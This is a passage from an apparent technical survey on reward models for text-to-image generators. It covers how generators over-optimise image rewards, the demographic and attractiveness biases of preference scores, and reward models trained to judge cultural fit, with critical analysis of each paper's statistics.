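To find the targets, Ba and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and scored each with CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. The upper Pareto frontier of those 50 became the prompt's target. During training, the program uses optimal transport to match new images that fall short of the frontier with points on it, minimising the total squared distance between their reward scores. It then backpropagates that distance through the reward models and the last two denoising steps.

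A second safeguard removes bad rewards during the run. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks new images for each reward's known faults, such as over-saturation and vertical stripes for HPS or pixelated textures for CLIP. If it finds one, the program drops that reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The program dropped HPS first, at step 200, and eventually only ICT and HP remained. The targets then come from the current generator's best images. On 200 test cases, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time about whether over-optimisation had occurred.

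The two surviving rewards, ICT and HP, also predicted human choices most accurately, at about 88%, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. The comparison probably favours them, because one of its two datasets comes from the same earlier paper as they do. HP was the most accurate of all even though it never receives the prompt, so the images in each test pair must differ mostly in looks.

The main automatic measure is the share of images that beat the original generator's on both ICT and HP, the two scores the new method optimises. The new method reached 48.0%, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative, training on HP alone. Only 17.1% of its images improved on all four rewards, and it won on CLIP similarity just 43.6% of the time. Three scores not used in training rose slightly: PickScore from 22.74 to 22.82, ImageReward from 1.15 to 1.18 and the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.36.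 PickScore isn't fully independent of the method, though, because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic, which Ba and colleagues used to decide which rewards were strong.

This method has the best human results of any remedy discussed here. Ten annotators compared images generated from DiffusionDB prompts for prompt fidelity and visual appeal. They preferred the new method to the original generator 76.3% of the time, to a weighted mix of the four rewards 79.6% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61.3% of the time. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/93, which suggests about 93 judgments per comparison, even though the study covered 300 prompts. If so, the 61.3% has a standard error of about five points, but the preference over the original generator is well beyond chance.

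### Larger reward models

All these methods work around the reward model's mistakes. A better reward model would make fewer, and Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) claim in *RewardDance* that the main way to improve one is to make it larger. Their team at ByteDance trained reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Each model compares a new image with a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The reference is one of the best images from a batch of up to 16.

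They fine-tuned ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 and FLUX.1-dev with ReFL, and separately used the rewards to guide search over paths. People then checked whether the images showed the main elements of 240 prompts. The last three columns give the scores out of 100.

| Reward model | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, other datasets | Seedream, fine-tuned | FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | Seedream, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
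| None | – | – | 74.1 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 | 70.7 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 | 72.2 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 | 73.0 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 | 73.6 | 80.5 |

Larger reward models clearly helped Seedream. On FLUX.1-dev, the smallest one gave more than half of the total gain. A reward model's accuracy on the ImageReward and HPS datasets predicted the results better than its accuracy on pairs like its training data. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on pairs like the training data but much better for training Seedream.

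Training the 8-billion-parameter model on written explanations as well as answers also helped, raising the Seedream score from 81.6 to 83.6. Learning to explain its choices seems to have made the model choose better, even though it doesn't write explanations while it trains the generator. It gives its answer first, and the program needs only the probability of "yes". Replacing an ordinary reward head with a yes-or-no answer raised the score only from 80.7 to 81.0.

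Wu and colleagues go further and say that large reward models resolve over-optimisation. Their evidence is the variance of the reward during training, measured over windows of 1,000 iterations. Scores from the small reward models soon settled into a narrow band, while those from the 26-billion-parameter model stayed widely spread until late in training. The paper interprets this spread as a sign that the generator was still exploring and hadn't collapsed onto one kind of picture.

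Sustained variance can have other causes. A reward model that added random noise to every score would keep the variance high indefinitely. Scores can also vary because some prompts are harder than others, even if the generator makes the same picture every time for each prompt. Two reward models may also spread their scores differently over identical images, so their variances aren't directly comparable.

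A narrow band of scores doesn't prove collapse either. A score between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5 when its average is 0.5, but at most 0.22 when its average is 0.95. The variance has to shrink as the average approaches 1, whether the images improved or the generator exploited the reward. Showing that larger models resist over-optimisation would require measuring diversity among images for the same prompt and having people rate images from several points in each run.

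The human ratings are better evidence than the variance, but they measure only alignment. A generator could draw the right number of cats and over-saturate every picture without lowering its ratings. The benefit of size is consistent with what Gao and colleagues found for language models, where quality began to fall later with larger reward models. It still fell, however, and He and colleagues make a similar objection to RewardDance, that a larger model remains vulnerable to images unlike its training data. The artifact check that Hong and colleagues added to existing rewards takes less compute, but it covers only the faults described in its question.

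### Keeping search close to ordinary images

ReNO's gradient search over the starting noise can find images that the generator would almost never make by chance, because it restricts only the noise's length. *MIRA* (2025) restricts the images instead, by searching for a starting noise that raises the reward while keeping the distribution of output images close to the generator's ordinary one. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so MIRA estimates the change in distribution from the diffusion model's score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. This works much like a KL penalty in training, but it leaves the weights unchanged and applies to one request at a time.

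The paper's conclusion reports that MIRA typically wins more than 60% of direct comparisons with other methods, but doesn't specify whether people or automatic scores picked the winners. This makes the figure weaker evidence than the human win rates for per-prompt targets. MIRA also needs extra computation for every image, and its estimate may become unreliable on complex or unusual prompts, which are often the ones where ordinary sampling works worst and a user would most want to search.

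## Demographic and cultural errors of general-purpose rewards

Held-out scores and human quality ratings can reveal over-saturated colours or a bent tennis racket. They are much less likely to reveal that a generator has started drawing every doctor as a White man, because each picture may be sharp, attractive and true to the prompt. Raters can just as easily miss that a well-lit plate of buns is the wrong food for an occasion if they don't know the right one. General preference rewards make both demographic and cultural errors, and these are systematic enough for a generator steered by the rewards to reproduce them.

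### How noise optimisation changed the people in the pictures

The most direct evidence on demographics comes from *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which ran ReNO, the gradient search over starting noise, on three one-step generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. Each search took 100 steps and optimized one reward.

In their test of sexualised content, the prompts named a person's gender and sometimes a race and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier graded the images from before and after the search, and the researchers counted every grade above "neutral". PickScore raised the rate of such images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The share of the visible person that was bare body skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. On SD-Turbo,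 ImageReward and the aesthetic reward produced a similar gender gap in the rate of sexualised images. PickScore's training data may be part of the reason, since Pick-a-Pic's anonymous users could write any prompt they liked, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

The test of race used prompts that named only an occupation and its setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Generators tend to draw the same kind of person for such a prompt, so the researchers first found starting noises that produced other kinds of people, such as a Black female doctor, from these prompts. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders by adjusting the noise until the image's CLIP embedding was close to those of reference pictures. They then ran ReNO from these noises. To label the person's race and gender before and after ReNO, they compared the image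 with photographs of real people who had stated their own.

HPS turned 89.2% of the images of non-White subjects into images classified as White. ImageReward did so for 76.1% and CLIP for 36.2%. For Black subjects alone, the figure was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Images classified as White at the start nearly always stayed that way. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images classified as female into images classified as male.

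Some of this drift could come from the method. The starting noises had been tuned to produce a person the generator rarely draws for that prompt, so almost any further change might bring back its usual White doctor. But if the noises were that fragile, non-White subjects would also have lost their classification when the researchers ran the search in reverse to lower the score, and most kept it.

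The exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the results. Automatic classifiers labelled all the images, and both the search for starting noises and the race labels relied on CLIP embeddings, so a bias in CLIP could affect both. Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested only ReNO, not reinforcement learning, other fine-tuning methods or best-of-n selection.

### Scoring people who differ only in race or gender

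To find out whether the scores themselves favour some groups, the same researchers took three existing datasets of matched images, in which the perceived race or gender of the person changes and most other things stay the same. For each prompt, they fitted

score = base + race effect + gender effect + combined effect of race and gender

with scores in standard deviations. If a reward measured only image quality, the last three terms would be close to zero.

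HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. This is closer to a stereotype, since the score depends on which group the model associates with which word.

Occupations produced the largest gender gaps in reward scores. Images tended to score higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job in the United States. Men's images still scored higher in a substantial number of female-majority jobs, but women's images did not have the same advantage in male-majority jobs. The gaps were smaller in a dataset whose pictures show uniforms and workplaces. A reward model may be using gender as a clue to the occupation when the picture has few other clues.

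Some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. A larger problem is that another audit ranked the groups in a different order. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used FLUX to draw people of seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday activities, then scored the images against prompts that didn't mention ethnicity. HPSv2.0 gave White subjects the lowest average score and Middle Eastern subjects the highest, though the differences were small. The newer HPSv2.1 scored Latino subjects highest and Black subjects lowest.

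The results for gender also vary. HPSv2.0 scored images of men 0.60 standard deviations higher than images of women in the same activity, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women about 0.1 higher. A reward's demographic preferences seem to depend on the version, the prompts and the generator that made the images, so a developer can't safely rely on someone else's audit.

### Attractive faces

A preference for attractive faces appears more consistently. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the two real photographs in each set removes most differences in image quality, and participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect appeared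 when they ranked by fidelity and was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

The researchers then edited 100 photographs along 40 labelled attributes, such as "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat", and measured how closely the strength of each edit followed each reward.

| Reward | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes |
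|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

"Attractive" was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or the LAION aesthetic predictor. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both start from CLIP, so they probably learned their preference for attractiveness from people's choices. The editing program may have changed other features along with attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness labels on unedited photographs, at 0.35.

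ImageReward's lower figure fits its annotation instructions, which covered alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also describes ImageReward as giving more weight to alignment than PickScore does. When the captions described each face in detail, the link between ImageReward's score and attractiveness disappeared, but it persisted for the other four.

The preference can override an explicit request. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 to optimize PixArt-α's images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The images' average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, so the reward increased as the images moved away from the prompt. In a related run with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. ImageReward, by contrast, had shifted images toward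 men when the prompts named occupations.

The researchers also tested a simple correction:

adjusted score = score + b × predicted attractiveness + constant

They used 1,000 images to choose b so that the score became nearly independent of attractiveness but otherwise changed little. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction takes little compute, but if the more attractive faces were also better drawn, it would remove some information about quality. It also needs a second model to measure the unwanted attribute, so it works only for biases that somebody has already noticed.

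### From a skewed score to a skewed generator

Even a moderate gap in scores has a large effect on selection. Suppose half of a generator's images for a prompt show men, and the reward scores them 0.6 standard deviations higher, as HPSv2.0 did. If scores within each group are normally distributed with the same spread, best-of-4 returns a man about 65% of the time and best-of-64 about 80%, although the skew would not be visible in any single selected image.

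Cai and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning experimentally by training copies of one video generator on the gradients of different image rewards. They trained two of these rewards themselves, on about 2.9 million image pairs that matched in activity and ethnicity but differed in gender. One reward was trained with the man always labelled as preferred, and the other with the woman always preferred. The test prompts named an ethnicity and an activity but not a gender. The shares of men below are converted from the paper's balance score.

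| Training reward | Reward's gap between men and women (standard deviations) | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 in favour of men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 in favour of women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 in favour of women | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 in favour of men | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | 0.74 in favour of women | 65% |

In every case, training moved the generator in the direction of the reward's gap, but the size of the gap was a poor predictor of the size of the change. HPSv2.1's slight preference for women had about as much effect as a preference seven times larger, so a small bias in an audit may not have a small effect after training. Here, the preference for women happened to correct a generator that drew mostly men, but it might have created a new imbalance in a balanced generator.

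Multimodal language models labelled the people in these videos, but their gender labels matched the majority of human annotators in 99% of a sample of 400. Ethnicity is harder to assess because, when the prompt did not name a group, the generator showed almost no one from several of the seven groups before or after training.

Mannering and colleagues found similar effects in still images. After they fine-tuned a face generator on PickScore, its faces became younger and more often female, and many non-White faces became White. They too used the reward's gradient. Policy-gradient methods would receive the same scores and might well shift the generator's outputs in the same direction, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

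### What people expected and didn't see

An image can show the right people but depict the occasion incorrectly. CulturalFrames measures such errors by separating explicit expectations from implicit ones. For a prompt about a couple exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding, the couple and the vows are explicit, while the sacred fire and the priest are implicit.

Nayak and colleagues used GPT-4o to write prompts about everyday scenes, based on short passages from the Cultural Atlas, an educational website about customs in different countries. Two language models removed prompts that were too abstract or impossible to draw. The researchers then kept a prompt only if at least two of three people from the relevant country agreed that the scene was realistic and fitted their culture. The final 983 prompts cover greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile,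 China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image were each given every prompt once. The closed systems refused some prompts. Imagen 3 refused 290, mostly because of its rules against depicting children. After all refusals, 3,637 images remained.

Three annotators from the relevant country rated each image, and 390 people gave 10,911 ratings in total. The annotators were born in the country, held its nationality and spent most of their childhood there. Except for the Chinese group, they still lived there. They gave each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for its match to the prompt and its cultural setting. For scores below 1, they had to say whether explicit elements, implicit elements or both were at fault, and explain why. They also flagged stereotypes, rated visual quality and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

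For the 44% of ratings below full marks, annotators divided the blame as follows.

| Elements at fault | Share of imperfect ratings | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 50.3% | 22% |
| Implicit only | 31.2% | 14% |
| Both | 17.9% | 8% |

In the paper's headline figures, 68% of imperfect ratings involve explicit elements and 49% involve implicit ones. Each figure is the sum of the last row and one of the other rows. The two total more than 100% because ratings that involve both kinds of element are counted twice.

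The 44% is a rate of imperfect ratings, not of failed images, because it includes the half marks that annotators were supposed to give when an image got most of the prompt right. Explicit errors can also be hard for a general alignment score to detect, because some of them depend on the same knowledge as the implicit ones. One prompt asked for a porridge feast at China's Laba Festival, and two annotators objected that the image showed the wrong kind of porridge. One of them added that the real dish has at least eight ingredients. The prompt names the porridge, but a model that only checks whether porridge is present would miss the error. Annotators also often marked words such as "Iranian" or "Japanese" as badly depicted, sometimes because the image lacked a detail that the prompt didn't state.

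About two-thirds of the comments in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit elements, but only about one-third did in Japan and Iran, where people more often pointed out missing rituals, clothing or local settings. A reward based only on the words of the prompt would therefore leave out more of what Japanese and Iranian users care about. Average alignment ratings were 0.85 for GPT-Image, 0.79 for Imagen 3, 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.63 for FLUX.1-dev.

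Across all images, the overall score correlated more strongly with prompt alignment (rank correlation 0.68) than with visual quality (0.45). This seems to reverse the priority in the HPDv2 instructions, which put looks first, but some of the difference comes from the wording of the overall question, which asked how well the image reflected the prompt. The result doesn't prove that people choosing freely between pictures of their own culture would put accuracy before looks.

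### How well general scores match local annotators

Nayak and colleagues compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. The two best were UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on general human judgments, and VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and a written reason. The table gives the rank correlations with the annotators' ratings for both, and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model UnifiedReward was trained from.

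| Score | Prompt alignment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without that training | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Between annotators | 0.38 | 0.42 |

HPSv2 did poorly on the overall score. It did relatively better on visual quality, though every automatic score was weak there. CLIPScore was poor throughout. TIFA, which generates questions from the prompt and checks the answers against the image, trailed the two leaders on alignment, perhaps because its questions cover only explicit elements.

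UnifiedReward improves on its base model even though its training didn't target cultural scenes, so a fair part of the problem seems to be that multimodal models not trained to judge images are bad at it in general. But the models also lack knowledge, and telling them to consider what a prompt leaves unsaid helps only if they know what that is. Four language models compared VIEScore's written reasons with the annotators' complaints and rated the match only 2.19 out of 5 on average. Giving VIEScore the annotators' own instructions, which explain implicit elements, raised this to 2.37 and the correlation on alignment from 0.30 to 0.32.

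### How much disagreement limits a score

At first sight, 0.31 against 0.38 between people suggests that UnifiedReward is almost as good as possible. But agreement between two individuals isn't a ceiling for a model. Suppose each rating is the group's shared opinion plus a personal difference, and that two annotators' ratings have a correlation of r. A score that captured the shared opinion perfectly would then reach

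√r with one annotator's ratings

√(3r / (1 + 2r)) with the average of three annotators

For r = 0.38, these limits are 0.62 and 0.80. The formulas are only approximate for rank correlations on a three-point scale, but both limits are well above 0.31. Dividing 0.31 by each limit gives a correlation with the shared opinion of about 0.5 if the comparison uses single ratings, or about 0.4 if it uses averages.

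Even that may overstate how useful the score would be for steering. CulturalFrames has one image per generator for each prompt, so part of a score's correlation comes from differences between generators, such as GPT-Image tending to do better than FLUX.1-dev, or from some prompts being easier than others. These correlations don't show how well the score ranks one generator's images for the same prompt.

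The annotators' agreement was also low by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), which was 0.32 for alignment, 0.28 for visual quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Some of the disagreement is only about how strict to be. The two annotators who objected to the porridge described the same fault, but one gave the image 0 and the other 0.5. Asking people to choose between two images would remove this kind of difference, since a strict judge and a lenient one can still prefer the same image.

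Other differences are real disagreements that would remain under any rating scale. One annotator criticised the clothing of children learning Sikh hymns, while another thought the children looked foreign. Groups within a country may also see images differently. In Chile, women gave an average alignment rating of 0.80 and men 0.68, while annotators aged 18 to 24 gave 0.77 and those over 45 gave 0.45. The over-45 group may be very small, so its figure is unreliable. Still, 78% of the Chilean annotators were men and their average age was 31, so a reward trained on their average ratings would mostly reflect the views of young men.

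### Annotators, prompts and web data

Generators and reward models both start from skewed web data. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Ismaila and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators on prompts for six countries and on matching prompts that named no country. The images without a country were closest to those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same mix of visual patterns. The images for China and Korea were about as close to each other. The paper attributes the result to unbalanced training data, which is plausible but untested, since the researchers didn't retrain any generator on different data. The demographic gaps that Abdel Magid and colleagues found in their audit of CLIP also support this explanation, because CLIP learned from web captions and not from people's preferences.

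Seo and colleagues also showed that standard scores can miss a loss of cultural accuracy. They had image-editing models rework a picture five times in a row to fit a stated country. Reviewers from that country saw cultural accuracy decline, while conventional automatic measures, including CLIPScore and an aesthetic reward, stayed flat or improved. A developer using either of those two scores to choose between versions would have had no reason to stop editing.

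Preference training creates some biases and reverses others, so web data can't explain them all. In the audit by Cai and colleagues, CLIP scored women slightly higher than men, but HPSv2.0, which is CLIP retrained on HPDv2, scored men much higher. The choices in HPDv2 favoured men in 18 of 26 activities, and those in Pick-a-Pic favoured women in 11 of 18. With so few activities, neither split is conclusive, but the rewards trained on each dataset favour the same gender as the dataset does. The two rewards trained on deliberately one-sided labels are stronger evidence that preference training changes bias, because the researchers controlled which gender the labels favoured.

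It is harder to establish whether the annotators' nationality matters as much. Nayak and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 did poorly because its annotators and prompts lacked diversity. It may instead have done poorly because its annotators answered a different question from those for CulturalFrames, in which case it might have done so even with annotators from all ten countries. Prompts matter because an annotator who knows about a Polish spring ritual or a Chinese festival has little chance to pass that knowledge on if few prompts in a preference dataset concern such subjects. None of these studies had people from several countries judge the same images under the same instructions, which would separate the effect of the annotators' background from that of the question they answered.

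## Reward models trained for cultural fit

A cultural reward model can use the same network and training loss as a general preference reward. It differs in the question its annotators answer and where they come from.

| Reward | Question it answers | Who supplies the labels | Knowledge it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Does the picture look good? | People who rate single pictures | What most people find attractive | Anything that depends on the prompt |
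| General preference | Which image would people choose? | Web users or hired annotators of any background | How people weigh looks against the prompt | Errors that those annotators don't recognise |
| Text-image alignment | Does the image show what the prompt states? | Usually no dedicated annotators, since the base models learn from captions and questions about images | What the words in the prompt look like | What the prompt leaves unsaid |
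| Cultural | Does the image fit the setting that the prompt names or implies? | People from that setting | Local food, dress, rituals and manners | The views of groups missing from its annotators |

Prompts often name a dish or ceremony, so an alignment score can catch some cultural errors. A separate cultural reward is worth training only if it catches errors that an alignment score misses.

### The Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Model

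Chang and Chen built their Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Model on Phi-3.5-vision, a multimodal language model with 4.2 billion parameters. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of images from CulturalFrames, whose annotators rated images of their own countries. In each pair, the higher-rated image counts as the preferred one.

The program puts the same instruction before every prompt, telling the model to judge how well the image fits the prompt and "its expected implicit cultural context", and to penalise out-of-place elements and generic stereotypes. The instruction also lists five areas to check: family life, greetings, dining, religion and festivals. It doesn't mention any country or custom, so the knowledge that, for example, a Hindu wedding has a sacred fire must come from the base model or the training pairs.

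Chang and Chen had only 3,323 pairs in total and used about 70% for training, or roughly 2,300 pairs and 230 per country. By comparison, Zhou and colleagues used about 158,000 pairs to train the alignment version of LLaVA-Reward on the same base model. Training on 2,300 pairs can teach a model to apply what it already knows, but it probably can't teach it much about the customs of ten countries. Chang and Chen froze most of the network and trained about 308 million weights, 7% of the total.

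### How the reward head uses the image

Information about small objects, such as chopsticks on a table, can fade as it passes through a language model's layers. An ordinary reward head uses only the model's final internal state, so it may have little of this information. Skip-connection cross-attention (SkipCA) gives the reward head direct access to the image patches as they were before entering the language model.

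The head turns the language model's final state into a list of numbers q, and each image patch j into two lists, kⱼ and vⱼ. It then computes

weight of patch j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all patches)

reward = linear layer(weighted average of all vⱼ)

where d is the length of q, and q · kⱼ is large when the two lists match well. The weights add up to 1.

Because the last layer is linear, the reward is also a weighted average of one score per patch. The patches come from a stage before the language model, so the prompt affects their weights but not their scores. Suppose an image had just two patches, chopsticks with a score of 2.0 and a tablecloth with 0.5. For a Chinese family meal, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a reward of 1.7. For a Brazilian one, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give 0.8. A missing object has no patch, so the model can lower the reward for a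 missing sacred fire only by giving more weight to low-scoring patches elsewhere. This follows from the published formula, but an implementation may contain extra connections.

Chang and Chen describe SkipCA as part of their own framework and don't cite LLaVA-Reward, where Zhou and colleagues had published the same module in 2025 with the same base model and frozen parts. Zhou and colleagues had adapted it from ImageGuard, a safety classifier that mixes image information back in at several layers. The new parts of the cultural model are its instruction and training data.

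The evidence for SkipCA is mixed. On MJ-Bench with ties counted, Zhou and colleagues found that SkipCA raised accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2% on safety and from 87.3% to 91.1% on visual faults, but lowered it from 68.2% to 66.1% on alignment. In the cultural model, replacing SkipCA with an ordinary head lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.1%, a difference of about 12 test pairs that could be due to chance.

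### Accuracy and speed

Chang and Chen compared their model with four general-purpose scorers. The two correlations compare each scorer's numbers with people's ratings.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.60% | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.01 |
| PickScore | 67.96% | 0.223 | 0.146 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% | 0.405 | 0.267 | 0.42, over the internet |
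| VQAScore | 76.83% | 0.432 | 0.363 | 2.82 |
| Cultural reward model | 83.49% | 0.527 | 0.375 | 0.21 |

The reward model scores an image in 0.21 seconds, so a batch of 64 takes about 13 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with three minutes for VQAScore. The gap is probably due to VQAScore's size, 11 billion parameters, though there may be other reasons. Chang and Chen attribute the speed to avoiding text generation, but VQAScore doesn't generate text either, because it uses the probability of the word "yes". In timings by Zhou and colleagues, another scorer based on a word's probability took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.35 for LLaVA-Reward.

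### How far to trust the 83%

The abstract reports the accuracy as a result on 3,323 pairs, but Chang and Chen split those pairs into training, validation and test sets, and the test set has only about 15% of them, or roughly 500. The 83.49% accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the lead over VQAScore is probably real.

The test pairs may not be fully independent of the training pairs, however. CulturalFrames has 983 prompts, each with three or four pairs on average, and pairs from the same prompt often share images. Chang and Chen don't say whether they kept all pairs from one prompt in the same set. If they divided the pairs at random, more than nine in ten test pairs would share a prompt with a training pair. The model could then have judged some test pairs correctly by memorising which images were preferred in training.

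Chang and Chen also removed pairs with small differences in rating, which they put at about 9% of the total. Four images for one prompt make six pairs, so CulturalFrames has enough images for about 5,000 pairs even after the generators' refusals. Chang and Chen started from about 3,650, and the pairs already missing may include some with equal ratings.

None of the rival scorers had been trained on CulturalFrames, and Chang and Chen acknowledge that this may explain part of their model's lead. Training on this data could give a model an advantage that has nothing to do with culture. Since Nayak and colleagues made one image per generator for each prompt, every pair compares two generators. A model that had only learned to recognise the style of GPT-Image, the best-rated generator, would do better than chance, but that skill is useless for steering a single generator. A simple check would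 be to measure the accuracy of always choosing the image from the generator with the higher average rating.

The comparison leaves out UnifiedReward, one of the two scores that agreed best with local annotators in the original CulturalFrames study. It also leaves out LLaVA-Reward, which would have been the most informative baseline. LLaVA-Reward has an almost identical design but was trained on general data, so including it would have shown how much the cultural pairs contributed.

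The importance of the instruction is also uncertain. Accuracy fell to 74.68% without it, the largest drop in any of the paper's tests of single components. But Chang and Chen trained the model with the instruction in every example and removed it only for testing, so some of the drop may reflect unfamiliar input. The instruction is the same for every image, so it can't supply facts about any particular prompt, and a model trained without it might have learned much the same thing from the pairs. Testing this would require a second training run without the instruction.

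It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from implicit expectations. In one of the paper's three example pairs, for a priest blessing herbs in a German church, the annotator objected that the rejected image doesn't show a church, which is an explicit error. In another, the sticks don't touch the taiko drums at a Japanese festival, which could be a drawing fault as much as a cultural one. VQAScore reaches 76.83% by checking whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so a large share of the test pairs probably differ in explicit content. Separate accuracies for explicit and implicit errors would make this clear, but Chang and Chen report only the total.

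The result is reasonable evidence that ratings from local people improve a reward model's accuracy on clear-cut pairs of images from different generators, but much weaker evidence that the model can recognise unstated customs or rank several similar images from one generator.

### Why 83% accuracy and a correlation of 0.53 are compatible

An accuracy of 83% is compatible with a correlation of 0.53 because accuracy compares two images for the same prompt, while correlation compares images across all prompts. Bradley-Terry training uses only score differences within a prompt, so it doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. The following invented scores show how much the two measures can differ.

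| Prompt and image | People's rating | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding, image A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wedding, image B | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Family meal, image A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Family meal, image B | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The reward orders both pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But its correlation with the ratings across the four images is −0.12, because it scores images for the wedding prompt higher overall.

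The Kendall coefficient is the share of all image pairs in the set that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Ignoring ties, the cultural model's coefficient of 0.375 means that it orders about 69% of pairs correctly, compared with about 68% for VQAScore, whose coefficient is 0.363. The cultural model therefore has almost no lead when the images come from different prompts. It does better on the main test because those pairs share a prompt and exclude close calls.

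For steering, a reward model's accuracy within a prompt matters more than whether its scores are comparable across prompts. Comparability matters for rejecting every image below a fixed score or finding out which countries a generator depicts worst.

### Scorers that use outside knowledge

A reward model that relies only on its weights can't recognise a rare dish missing from its training data, so several scorers also use outside material.

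*CAIRe* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) matches an image to an entry in BabelNet, a knowledge base with 6 million entries. It finds the 20 entries with the most similar pictures and keeps the one whose name fits the image best. A language model then rates the image's relevance to a given culture from 1 to 5, using the Wikipedia article for that entry and usually the image as well.

Retrieval helps most with rare things. On photographs of 68 obscure items, Qwen2.5-VL had an F1 score, which combines missed labels and false ones, of 41.0 alone and 65.5 with the retrieved article. A text-only model that received the article but not the photograph scored slightly higher, at 68.9. The gain was much smaller for generated images of common subjects such as weddings and breakfasts, where retrieval raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.52 to 0.56.

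CAIRe measures something different from a cultural reward model, because an image can be highly relevant to a country and still be wrong for the prompt. An image of dumplings would probably get a high score for China even if the prompt asked for baozi, since both are Chinese food. Retrieval can also hide a generator's mistakes. If a badly drawn feijoada still matches the entry for feijoada, the retrieved article describes the real dish rather than the flawed image. Yayavaram and colleagues also warn that CAIRe could reinforce stereotypes by giving some cultural elements too much weight.

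CultDiff-S compares generated images with real photographs. For *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of buildings, clothes and food from ten countries, and three people per country rated how closely generated images resembled them. The researchers then trained an image encoder to give matching images similar embeddings. The metric's scores had a Spearman rank correlation of only 0.18 with the human ratings. LPIPS, a general measure of visual difference, should correlate negatively with similarity ratings, and its correlation was −0.14, so CultDiff-S is only slightly better.

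The training method may be part of the cause. Bayramli and colleagues weight each generated image by its human rating, even when the image is used as an example of a bad match. The worst images therefore have the least influence on training, although they should be the clearest examples of what to avoid.

Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, study what happens when a prompt gives the generator more information. Banku is a type of dumpling from Ghana, but a generator that receives only the name may draw a bank. If adding "dumpling" and "Ghana" changes the picture completely, the generator probably didn't know the dish. Two of the three kinds of CuRe scorer need extra images from the generator, so they measure the generator's knowledge more than the quality of one picture. The remaining kind can score a single image:

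score = ½ × [similarity to the item's name + similarity to its category and country]

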